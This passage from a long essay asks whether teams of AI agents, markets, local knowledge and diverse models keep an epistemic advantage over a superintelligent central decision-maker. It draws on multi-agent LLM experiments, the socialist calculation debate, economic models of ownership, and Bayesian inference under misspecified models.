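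Even if the threshold is real, 45 per cent is a score on a particular set of tasks, not a level of intelligence. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models, all with higher general capability ratings than those in the main experiment. On the web research benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone and 48 per cent in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 36 per cent alone to 50 per cent in its best team, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48. Choosing the best of four team designs after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit of teams, but the gains had not obviously disappeared in more capable models. A superintelligence would presumably also score below 45 per cent on some problems, and the rule gives no reason to expect a team to be useless on those.

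### Agents that serve customers

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45 per cent rule in a new setting: customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another AI model playing the customer. They compared a single agent with a team of three made from the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. The study covered six models and about 7,950 conversations.

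The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. The rule predicts that a team will help when the single agent scores below 45 per cent, and only two combinations were clearly below that level. In those two, the single agent scored 32.7 and 34.0 per cent, and the team scored 19.3 and 12.0 per cent, respectively.

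Much of the loss came from the amount of text that talking required. Yang and Shi limited how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a team could write in each conversation, and conversations that hit the limit accounted for about three quarters of the loss. Without a limit, one of the two losing teams matched its single agent, but it typically wrote 5.5 times as much. The team wasn't noticeably better at avoiding serious errors either. Wrongful changes to the company's records occurred in 55 of the single agent's 1,950 conversations and 43 of the team's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

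But the team was handicapped. Its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when told to change records, the database agent followed the order exactly only a quarter of the time, though the study's plan had required 90 per cent. The authors found a partial remedy but did not repeat the main experiment with it. The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. With a different one, the airline team that had tied gained 10 points.

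These results show that a team can do worse than a single agent even when the agent is weak. They don't settle whether teams help less as models improve. The team's result worsened by an estimated 4 points for every 10-point rise in capability, but the margin of error ranged from 15 points worse to 7 points better.

Yang and Shi also identified a statistical trap for studies of this kind. Suppose that capability has no effect on what a team adds. A single agent that happens to be lucky on a test will get a high score, and the team, which did not share the luck, will seem to have lost ground. An unlucky agent will make its team look helpful. If a fraction λ of the variation in single-agent scores is real and the rest is luck, and the true slope is β, then plotting the team's gain against the single agent's score gives a slope of

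λβ − (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.9 and no true effect, the slope is −0.1. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by estimating each model's capability from its scores in the other two businesses. The same problem may have inflated the 15-out-of-16 result, because the single agent's score determined both which side of 45 per cent it fell on and whether the team had beaten it.

### Discussion or repeated attempts

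A team makes many more attempts at a question than an agent that answers once. To find out what discussion adds, researchers can compare the team with repeated sampling, where one model answers the same question several times and they take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies this way. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single greedy pass, in which the model answers once and always picks the most likely next token, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the team was compared with repeated sampling.

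That leaves 70 gains. By the audit's estimate, only 15 of the 53 had been clearly larger than chance to begin with. Six of the nine studies were sceptical re-examinations of teams, and one was the study by Kim and colleagues, so the proportions do not represent research on AI teams in general.

One of the nine, a 2025 study by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, found that a debate among five agents did better than a single attempt but worse than a simple vote on the agents' first answers, given before any of them had seen the others'. Averaged over 14 pairings of models and tests, the single attempt scored 67.0 per cent, the debate 71.5 per cent and the vote 74.7 per cent. If the study had compared debate only with a single attempt, debate would have seemed to add 4.5 points. The benefit came from having five answers, and the discussion then lost some of it.

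Repeated sampling is a little like consulting several judges, although the judges are copies of one model and cannot challenge one another. It works by removing slips, mistakes that a model makes on one attempt but not on the next. The benefit therefore depends on a limit of computation, as it did when the clerks compared totals.

### When everyone has the same evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proved a result, Proposition 3.1, that gives the compensation reply a precise form. Let Y be the correct answer and S the evidence that every agent has. Each of K agents may also have private evidence, X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>K</sub>, and H is the full record of their discussion. The expression I(Y; H | S) stands for how much H would reduce an ideal reasoner's uncertainty about Y if the reasoner already knew S. The proof has four steps:

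1. An agent's message depends only on its own evidence, the shared evidence, earlier messages and random choices that have nothing to do with the answer.
2. The whole discussion therefore depends only on the agents' evidence and those random choices.
3. Processing evidence cannot add to what it reveals about the answer, just as a summary of a witness statement cannot reveal more about a crime than the statement does. So I(Y; H | S) ≤ I(Y; X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>K</sub> | S).
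4. If the private evidence adds nothing to the shared evidence, the right-hand side is zero. Information is never negative, so the left-hand side is zero too.

An ideal reader who already has the shared evidence therefore learns nothing about the answer from the discussion. If the three clerks all have the same receipts, that reader knows the total from the receipts alone. Comparing totals still helps the clerks, because it does some of the computation for them. So we cannot infer from the proposition whether debate or repeated sampling works better for an actual model.

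The proposition assumes that nobody opens a new source or runs an outside check during the discussion, and that the reader connects evidence with answers correctly. The manager who never considered short coin rolls would not meet the second condition, however fast he could calculate. Under these conditions, I think the compensation reply is right, because discussion adds nothing once the evidence is shared and computation is unlimited.

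Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on exam questions that every agent could see in full. Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7 per cent. A vote over 16 separate attempts scored 58.1 per cent and used fewer tokens, though the difference in scores was within the margin of error. After debate, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five separate attempts.

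### When the evidence is split

Discussion could help even ideal reasoners if they have different evidence. In an extreme case, three people each hold a card randomly marked 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Any two people who pool their cards can still only guess, but all three together can work out the answer.

The Hidden Profile test in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's study used this idea. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four pieces of evidence that favoured the wrong candidate. Six other pieces favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of the six, so they had to pool what they knew.

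When the evidence was split among agents, those that debated chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time. This was better than the 7.7 per cent for a vote without discussion, but worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Together, the agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6 per cent of cases. A single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5 per cent and used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the debate.

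In a control condition, the agents read messages about other questions instead of one another's messages. The score rose to 24.8 per cent, so the agents did better with irrelevant messages than with real ones. They seem to have been reinforcing one another's mistake. When all five agents had chosen the wrong candidate, an agent changed its mind 4.4 per cent of the time after a real exchange and 63 per cent of the time after reading irrelevant messages.

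These failures come from a small model, and a better one might share its evidence more fully, but better reasoning does not guarantee this. In a smaller trial with 50 questions, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a larger model trained to reason at length, was right every time when it had all the evidence and wrong every time when the evidence was split. Of the text it produced, 94 per cent was reasoning that the other models could not see.

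A single agent easily beat the team when the experimenter gave it all ten pieces of evidence. A defender of the compensation reply could cite this result, but it shows only that a single reasoner does better once somebody has gathered the evidence, not how the evidence would be gathered.

### Teams of different models

Most of the teams in these studies consisted of copies of one model. Copies can catch one another's slips, but they have the same training and are likely to share many mistakes, so they are poor substitutes for independent critics. Teams of different models are a better test, and they can also show whether a weaker member has anything to offer a stronger one, which the Hong-Page model could not show.

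Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams of mixed models on web research. Three copies of GPT-5 debating one another scored 50 per cent. Replacing one copy with the much weaker GPT-5 nano gave 56 per cent, and replacing two gave 51. With only 100 questions, differences of this size could be due to chance. On average, the six mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher than teams made up only of the stronger model. The seven mixed teams with an orchestrator, a model that directs the others, scored an average of 12.6 points lower than the stronger model's own team. Only one of the 13 teams combined models from different companies. In that team, Gemini 2.5 Pro directed copies of GPT-5, and the team scored 17 per cent, 20 points below the comparison team.

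In a small exploratory test on 250 questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama with Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from another developer. The two models' errors overlapped less than those of copies, with the correlation between their correct answers falling by 0.175. Yet the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 points. Different errors can reveal that something is wrong, but a vote corrects the mistake only if the right answer gets more support than the wrong one.

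There are too few of these mixed teams, and the tests are too small, to show whether different models can correct one another. Proposition 3.1 does not rule this out, even for an ideal reader, because models trained on different material may bring different evidence to the same question. We also don't know how the results would change with a much larger gap in ability. GPT-5 nano is far weaker than GPT-5, but the gap between people and a superintelligence could be much greater.

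All of these experiments also use questions whose answers somebody already knows or can check, which lets researchers measure a single-agent baseline. Nobody could grade a large set of a superintelligence's predictions on questions like the one about the fifty-year treaty to see whether it scored above or below 45 per cent. People would have to rely largely on its own estimate of its accuracy, which is one of the things they would want an independent critic to check.

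## Knowledge spread among many people

An experimenter gave all ten pieces of evidence to the single agent that beat the team in the Hidden Profile test. Nobody does this for a government or the head office of a large firm. Farmers, shopkeepers and patients know many of the facts that should guide central decisions, and most of them have never written them down. A pluralist can therefore argue that decisions should stay with the people who know the facts. The strength of this argument against a superintelligence depends on whether central decision-makers lack the facts or only the power to calculate with them.

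### Hayek's problem and Lange's computer

Economists argued about this in the socialist calculation debate of the 1930s and 1940s. Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1935 that central planners would have to solve hundreds of thousands of equations, which would take more than a lifetime with the methods of the day. Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could avoid the equations by announcing prices, then raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up.

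Hayek changed his argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that only a problem of logic would remain if planners knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, but nobody knows all this. A shipping agent, for example, knows about a half-empty steamer leaving on Thursday that the planning board has not heard of. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

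Lange returned to the question in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), writing that he would now tell Hayek to put the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age, though he admitted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer. This is the compensation reply applied to markets. It is a good answer to what Hayek wrote in 1935, but not to his 1945 essay, because a computer can solve the equations only after somebody has filled in the numbers. Under the removal test, removing the limit on computation shrinks the market's advantage but leaves the part that comes from access to information.

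In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek went further and argued that some of the numbers do not exist until firms compete. Competition, like a race, is useful because nobody knows the result in advance. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu reads the 1945 essay as already being about creating information as much as using it. This idea makes Lange's position harder to defend, because a planner cannot collect facts that nobody has discovered. But a planner could also make discoveries by experiment, for example by opening two bakeries that use different methods and comparing their costs. Competition can lead to further discoveries if rival bakers try methods that the planner would not have thought worth testing.

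### Two limits in one model

A café chain can show how far the two limits come apart. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use one to illustrate a model with three parties: a head office, H, and two local managers, M1 and M2. Under centralised ownership H owns both cafés. Under decentralised ownership each manager owns her own. The model has three stages:

1. The parties choose who will own the cafés.
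2. Each party puts effort into the business. A manager might learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat and get to know local suppliers. No contract can specify this effort, so H cannot simply order it.
3. The business earns money and the parties bargain over it.

The bargaining follows the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the business across every order in which the parties could join. The managers cannot do business with each other without H. A manager's reward for a little extra effort is therefore one third of what the effort is worth when all three work together, plus one sixth of its worth when she works only with H, plus half of its worth when she works alone.

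Two numbers then matter. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when the people working together control both cafés instead of one, since they might, for example, share deliveries. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that she could still produce in her own café without H.

Let *v* be the value of her extra effort when she works with H and they control one café. Her reward when all three work together is the same whoever owns the cafés, so only the other two parts differ:

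- Centralised ownership: λ*v*/6. She has no café of her own, but H brings both.
- Decentralised ownership: *v*/6 + α*v*/2.

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, λ must be above 1.6. Owning both cafés also always gives H more reason to make an effort, so above this threshold all three parties work harder and the business earns more. Below it, centralisation can still earn more if H's effort matters much more than the managers'.

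So far, H could run a café as well as anyone. To represent Hayek's point, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next assume that each manager has inalienable knowledge, which she cannot hand over, and that her café is worthless without it. When H deals with M1 alone, owning M2's café no longer helps H, because M2 has the knowledge to run it. The multiplier no longer affects a manager's reward, which is *v*/6 if H owns her café and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns it herself. H's incentives are the same either way. Local ownership is therefore better for any α above zero, however fast H can think, even if λ is 100.

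They treat limited processing capacity separately. Suppose there are N cafés, all alike, and H can keep track of only K of them. Centralisation is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a head office that can follow ten cafés needs a λ above 12, while one that can follow all 100 needs only about 1.2. More computing power therefore steadily removes this part of the case for decentralisation, and the compensation reply is right about it.

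The model supports Hayek's conclusion for a different reason, though. All three parties end up working together, so the business uses the manager's knowledge whoever owns the café. Owning it strengthens her bargaining position, which gives her a reason to learn her customers' tastes. If she learned them out of pride or curiosity, ownership would make no difference in the model. The advantage of local ownership therefore depends on motive as well as on access to information. Davidson points out that Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, whose attack on socialist planning began the debate, had left incentives out of their argument.

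### What AI changes

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect powerful AI to loosen both limits, by increasing the number of cafés that H can follow and by turning knowledge that only the person on the spot used to have into data that H can copy. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now learn such things from till records. AI systems also learn experts' habits from recordings of their work. Once H can copy this knowledge, H can own it together with the café, and the rule λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

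Some firms centralised in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the rise in the four largest firms' share of US retail sales, from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. But firms grow for many reasons, and market share does not show whether head office makes the decisions or whether it makes them well.

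Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider several forces that could still favour decentralisation. AI systems often fail on rare cases for which they have little data, and people are still better at reading a face or folding laundry. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Even machines cannot foresee every contingency and write it into a contract. Laws may require human decisions, and people may prefer a human judge. They think that such cases will account for a shrinking share of the economy.

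The last two forces have little to do with finding the truth, and greater capability would weaken the first. The speed of light will limit a superintelligence as much as anyone else, so the rover will still need a decision-maker nearby. But that decision-maker doesn't have to be independent. It could be a copy of the central AI, which would probably make the same mistakes as the original.

Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, that AI could also move knowledge outwards. A franchise's head office often has the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the manual already covers much of the work in each branch. With AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand as well as a large company does. Goldfarb expects the technology to spread quickly, as the internet did, and thinks many people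 might then manage without a head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but expect the benefits of coordination to favour centralisation wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another.

Even if Goldfarb is right, a thousand restaurants with different owners could all take advice from the same AI. Decentralised ownership would then bring little of the epistemic advantage pluralists expect from it. Acemoglu's column raises a similar worry, that much of humanity might get its information from a single model. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed the result back to them in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their model, replacing several specialised local systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

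### Whether AI can have local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that AI can acquire much of what local people know. Davidson denies this. He distinguishes information, meaning facts that someone already has and that a search can find, from knowledge, which people produce as they act in a particular situation.

Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If somebody asked you out of the blue how much you would pay for a can of grapefruit-flavoured sparkling water, you probably could not say. You find out at the airport, where the can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or at a café on a hot day after a five-mile walk. Kiesling argues that nothing outside the market can reproduce this knowledge in advance. Davidson holds that AI works outside the market and in advance, and concludes that it can have information but not knowledge.

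This argument depends mostly on definitions. If knowledge arises only when people make choices in a market, and AI by definition stands outside the market, then no AI could have such knowledge, however capable it was. But an AI system need not stay outside the market. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The model made some very bad choices and didn't turn a profit, but it was making decisions in a real shop with real customers, so it had the context and lacked only the skill. Kiesling's example also supports the other side. If the walker herself cannot say what she would pay, a system with records of a million thirsty walkers might predict it better than she can.

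Davidson's factual evidence includes a 2023 study in which language models failed to generalise beyond their training data, and he qualifies some of his claims with "at present". His objection that AI learns only from the past also applies to human entrepreneurs, who he accepts find it hard to recognise something new. He therefore assumes, but does not show, that a superintelligence could not acquire local knowledge.

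He also describes how managers at General Motors, which had centralised many of its controls, discovered during a downturn in 1924 that they had no reliable figures for car sales. Alfred Sloan, the company's president, made dealers report their sales and paid an outside firm for data on new registrations. Davidson takes this as evidence that planning inside a firm depends on information from outside markets. It does, but Sloan solved the problem by bringing more information to the centre, as a defender of the compensation reply would recommend.

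A weaker version of Davidson's argument still holds. People discover some of their preferences only by choosing, so a planner has to offer people choices to learn those preferences. General Motors also had an outside check on its plans, because its customers could buy Fords instead. A planner who owned every car factory would need another way to tell whether the cars were any good.

Karadimas (2023), in *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*, observes that Hayek showed only a practical difficulty, which leaves open the possibility that an omniscient mind or machine with all the local knowledge could overcome it. He tries to rule this out by arguing that people on the spot observe events directly, while a planner works from representations that leave things out. The difference seems to be one of degree, because a manager's memory of the lunchtime queue also leaves things out,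 and a camera above the counter might leave out less.

### How much people would have to report

Even if people knew exactly what they wanted and answered every question honestly, and a planner could calculate anything, the planner would still have to get their answers. Hayek suggested judging plans and markets partly by whether it is easier to bring everyone's knowledge to one authority or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren quote Hayek's passage in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* to introduce a mathematical version of the question.

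Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, worked out how much bidders must communicate before a set of goods can go to the people who value them most. The goods might be radio licences, some of which are worth more together than apart. To describe her preferences in full, a bidder must value every possible bundle, and L different items make 2<sup>L</sup> − 1 bundles. For 30 items that is over a billion values, which would take 34 years to read out at one per second.

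A clever auctioneer would ask only the questions that mattered. Nisan and Segal proved that in the worst case this does not avoid the burden. The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one item and two bidders, who might value it at £1, £2 or £3:

1. Suppose the bidders and the planner would exchange exactly the same messages when both bidders value the item at £1 as when both value it at £3.
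2. Each bidder's messages depend only on her own value and on what the others have said so far. The messages would therefore also be the same if the first bidder's value were £1 and the second's £3, or the other way round.
3. The planner would give the item to the same bidder in both of these cases, and in one of them that would be the wrong bidder.
4. So each value that the two might share needs its own distinct set of messages.

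With many items, the same reasoning applies to whole lists of values. Each list that a bidder might have needs its own set of messages, so the exchange has to be long enough to convey one bidder's complete list. The proof does not depend on the planner's computing power.

The bound applies to markets as well as planners, so it is not a victory for Hayek. Nisan and Segal also proved that any procedure certain to find the best allocation must reveal prices that support it, meaning prices at which every bidder is content with what she gets. Segal, in a separate chapter, says that this formalises Hayek's insight about prices. In the hard cases, however, each bundle may need its own price, and different people may face different prices, unlike in a shop. Finding a billion such prices is no easier for a market than for a planner.

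If the items are substitutes for one another, one price per item is enough, and bidders can find those prices with little communication. But a planning board could also announce the prices, as Lange proposed in 1936. The bound is an argument against gathering everybody's full preferences in one place, but it gives no reason to prefer private owners to a planner who asks the same questions.

Accepting a less than perfect result doesn't always reduce the communication an auction needs. Bidders can get close to the best result with very little communication when the items are identical. But if the items differ, even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything to one bidder as a single lot requires an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

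A superintelligence might avoid some of this burden by guessing. In Nisan and Segal's worst case, a bidder can have almost any list of values, but real preferences have patterns, and a superintelligence with records of past purchases might infer most of a bidder's list without asking. It would still depend on people having made those purchases.

### Advice that replaces learning

People also have to keep learning for their knowledge to stay useful. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a model in which good advice from AI discourages people from learning. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of a disease and particular knowledge of her patient. When she works hard on a case, she learns about both, and the general knowledge eventually reaches other doctors. But she works for her own patient's sake and doesn't consider that wider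 benefit. If an AI system gives her accurate advice about the patient, she works less and the other doctors learn less.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the precision of the current stock, E is what this generation's efforts add and *d* is the amount of change, then the next generation's stock is given by

1/X<sub>next</sub> = 1/(X + E) + *d*.

For example, if X = 4, E = 1 and *d* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the stock stays at 4. If AI advice halves E, the stock falls to about 3.7 in the next generation and would eventually settle near 2.9 if effort stayed at the new level. But effort falls further, because understanding a patient's symptoms is less useful to a doctor who knows less about the disease.

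How far the stock of general knowledge falls depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards. If a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4 per cent, the stock settles at a lower level but does not vanish. If effort falls by more than 4 per cent, the stock can shrink to nothing, and it is certain to do so once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold. Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that particular knowledge is useless without general knowledge, so once the stock is gone, even excellent advice about the patient is worth nothing. Under some further conditions, moderately accurate AI makes people better off in the long run, but very accurate AI makes them worse off.

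*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique, objects that the result depends on how strongly effort responds, which nobody has measured. It cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, but only as partial evidence. It also rejects the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself.

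That last objection matters most for a superintelligence, which could presumably do medical research. Acemoglu and colleagues partly allow for this in an extension of the model, where AI generates some general knowledge but cannot fully replace human learning. The stock of general knowledge can then fall a long way, but not to zero. This result would not hold if the AI could fully replace human learning. A superintelligence might come close to doing so in medical science, but it would still have to learn from patients which side effects they can live with.

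In this model, the AI only advises people, who still make all their own decisions. So leaving decisions with local people does not guarantee that they will keep acquiring the knowledge that made them worth consulting.

### Being heard and having the decision

A planner can need people's knowledge without letting them decide anything. John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. In this division of labour, the wearer provides information and the shoemaker decides. A superintelligent shoemaker might measure feet so well that it seldom had to ask, but a wearer's report that the shoe still hurt would be strong evidence that the shoemaker had made a mistake.

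The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed Dewey's view in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). She values elections, protest and a free press partly because they let people report that a policy has failed. She also draws on Bina Agarwal's research on village groups that manage forests in India and Nepal. Women gathered much of the firewood and fodder, but men made most of the rules, so the groups lacked what the women knew about using the forest. The women could put this knowledge into words, but they had too little power to make the groups take account of it.

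Consulting people also does not protect against a ruler who does not care about the answer. In his column, Acemoglu recalls the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain as possible. His motives caused the famine, so better knowledge in Moscow would not have prevented it.

Even a well-meaning planner has reasons to leave some decisions with local people. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, café managers learn more when they own their cafés. Dahl described how subordinates distort their reports, and they have less reason to do so if their superior cannot punish them for bad news. A superintelligence might overcome both problems. It could perhaps observe a manager's effort directly and pay her for it, which the model rules out, and it could promise never to punish honesty. But if it controlled everything,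 subordinates would have to rely on its willingness to keep that promise.

The right to decide matters most when head office does not believe what local people report. A café manager who can only report that her customers dislike the new menu has to wait for head office to agree with her. If she owned the café, she could bring back the old menu that evening. She would usually be wrong when she disagreed with a superintelligent head office, but her mistake would put only one café's takings at risk, and those takings would show whether she had been right.

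## Wrong models that more data and computing power do not repair

A café manager who disagrees with head office may know a fact that head office lacks, or she may have thought of an explanation that nobody there has considered. Suppose head office has every till record from every café and calculates perfectly, but considers only prices and the menu as explanations for a fall in sales. If customers are leaving early because the new chairs are uncomfortable, more till records will not lead head office to that explanation. Head office is limited by its hypothesis class, the set of explanations it considers, rather than by computation or access to information.

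### Growing confidence in a false hypothesis

Bayesian reasoners normally come to believe the truth if it is among their hypotheses and they see enough data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior still narrows, under certain conditions, to a limited set of them as the data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer hypothesis classes, showing that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

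This divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts. If an outcome x really has probability q(x) and the hypothesis gives it probability p(x), then

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Suppose a coin lands heads 45 per cent of the time, but a reasoner allows only two possibilities, 20 per cent and 60 per cent. The divergence for 60 per cent is

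0.45 × ln(0.45/0.60) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.40) ≈ 0.046 nats,

and the same calculation for 20 per cent gives 0.159. The difference, 0.113, is the average amount that each toss adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 60 per cent. If the reasoner starts with equal credence in both, the expected log odds after 100 tosses are about 11.3, which corresponds to odds of some 80,000 to 1. We can check this directly. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, each tail halves them, and 3<sup>45</sup>/2<sup>55</sup> is about 82,000.

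About one in ten series of 100 tosses would favour 20 per cent instead, by chance. After 1,000 tosses this hardly ever happens, and the odds for 60 per cent are typically around 10<sup>49</sup> to 1. The reasoner is then practically certain of something false, despite applying Bayes' rule correctly.

The reasoner's predictions also got worse. It started with equal credence in the two hypotheses and expected heads 40 per cent of the time, a divergence of 0.005. By the end it expected heads 60 per cent of the time, and the divergence was about nine times as large.

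| Credence in 20% and 60% | Predicted share of heads | Divergence from the true 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 20% | 0.159 |
| 0 and 1 | 60% | 0.046 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 40% | 0.005 |
| 0.375 and 0.625 | 45% | 0 |

Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges, so the reasoner's confidence never settles. A fair coin shows how this can happen. If the reasoner considers only a 40 or 60 per cent chance of heads, both hypotheses are equally wrong, and the odds between them depend on how far heads or tails is ahead. A lead of 100 is quite ordinary in 10,000 tosses, and it gives odds of 1.5<sup>100</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1. Later the other side will take the lead, and the reasoner will become just as sure of the opposite hypothesis.

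Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, summarise the general pattern in a formula. If d is a hypothesis's divergence from the truth and d* is the smallest divergence in the class, then after n observations

posterior ≈ prior × e<sup>−n(d − d*)</sup>,

before rescaling. The prior appears once, but n grows with the data, so the data eventually outweigh any prior above zero. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly regards a wrong model as more troublesome than a wrong prior. With enough evenings, the two managers with the short till would agree about the cashier, but neither would ever suspect the bank's coin rolls.

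### Combining models that are all wrong

An equal mixture of the two wrong hypotheses predicts the 45 per cent coin far better than either does alone, because one is too low and the other too high. If the coin landed heads 70 per cent of the time, both would be too low. The 60 per cent hypothesis alone would have a divergence of 0.022, and mixing it equally with the other would raise that to 0.184. Combining different views therefore helps only if they are wrong in different directions.

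Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, made this precise. His result implies that

divergence of the mixture ≤ average divergence of its members − V,

where V measures how much the members disagree. To find V, take the variance of the probabilities that the members give to an outcome, divide it by twice the square of the highest probability that any model in the class gives to that outcome, and average over the outcomes as they really occur. If all the members make the same predictions, V is zero and mixing them achieves nothing.

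For the equal mixture, the average divergence is 0.102 and V is 0.042, so the mixture's divergence can be at most 0.060. It is actually 0.005, so the bound is loose, but it can still guide the choice of weights. Bayesian updating with plenty of data in effect minimises the average divergence and leaves out V, which puts all the weight on the single best hypothesis. Minimising the whole bound, the average divergence minus V, puts a weight of 0.84 on 60 per cent and 0.16 on 20 per cent. This mixture predicts heads 53 per cent of the time and has a divergence of 0.014, less than a third of the divergence under Bayesian updating.

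Masegosa also proved that choosing weights in this way brings no gain if the true model is in the class. Under the removal test, diversity therefore keeps this advantage when the reasoner has unlimited data and computing power, but loses it once the reasoner's hypotheses include the truth.

He tested the idea on small neural networks that classified images or filled in their missing halves. All the networks in an ensemble started out identical, so they could differ only because the training method rewarded disagreement. The ensembles predicted better than single networks. A related method that used a continuous spread of models was less reliable, and on one of the two image collections it classified no better than a single network.

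Statisticians can choose the weights by a method called stacking. They leave out one observation, fit each model to the rest and record the probability each model gives to the omitted observation. They repeat this for every observation, then choose the weights that would have given the mixture the best predictions. Bayesian model averaging instead weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, which makes little sense if none of them is true.

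In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) compared Bayesian averaging with stacking on measurements scattered around 3.4 in a bell curve. The eight candidate models had the same curve, centred on each whole number from 1 to 8. As the data grew, Bayesian averaging put all its weight on the nearest candidate, the model centred on 3. Stacking mixed the candidates and predicted better except in extremely small samples. The model centred on 3 has a divergence of 0.08 from the true curve, and a 60:40 mixture of the models centred on 3 and 4 reduces this to about 0.01. The divergence doesn't reach zero because no mixture of the candidates exactly matches the true curve.

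Yao and colleagues then added more and more copies of the model centred on 4, using samples of 15 measurements. Bayesian averaging counted each copy as further support, and its predictions got worse. Stacking's predictions hardly changed, because a copy adds nothing new to the mixture. A reader would make the same mistake as Bayesian averaging by counting several newspapers as separate confirmation of a story they all took from one news agency.

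Stacking was unstable in very small samples, and its best-known theoretical justification does not cover every case. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that, with enough data, stacking gives the Bayesian answer if a true model exists and someone could in principle write it down. The proof fails when nobody can specify the truth at all, which is the case that matters most here.

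Newer methods build the preference for mixtures into the updating rule. The posteriors in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) behave much like ordinary ones when the model is right, but stay spread over several hypotheses when a mixture predicts better. *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference* (2026) gives a case where a mixture can predict better than any single model even though no mixture matches the truth, as in the example with the bell curves. *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks* (2026) explains that the approach needs changes before it can score rival diagrams of which molecules in a cell affect which others, because a diagram makes no useful predictions until data have fixed its parameters.

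This supports pluralism only if somebody keeps the weaker models in use. If one forecasting firm always predicts 20 per cent heads and another always predicts 60 per cent, customers who compare their records will leave the 20 per cent firm, which is clearly worse, and it will close. The customers are then left with a forecast of 60 per cent, just like the Bayesian reasoner. The 20 per cent firm resembles W, the problem-solver in the Hong-Page model who ranked last but was the only one who could help R. A society has to value such a firm for what it adds to the others, not for its own record, and competition alone may not bring that about.

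### Whether a superintelligence would have the wrong models

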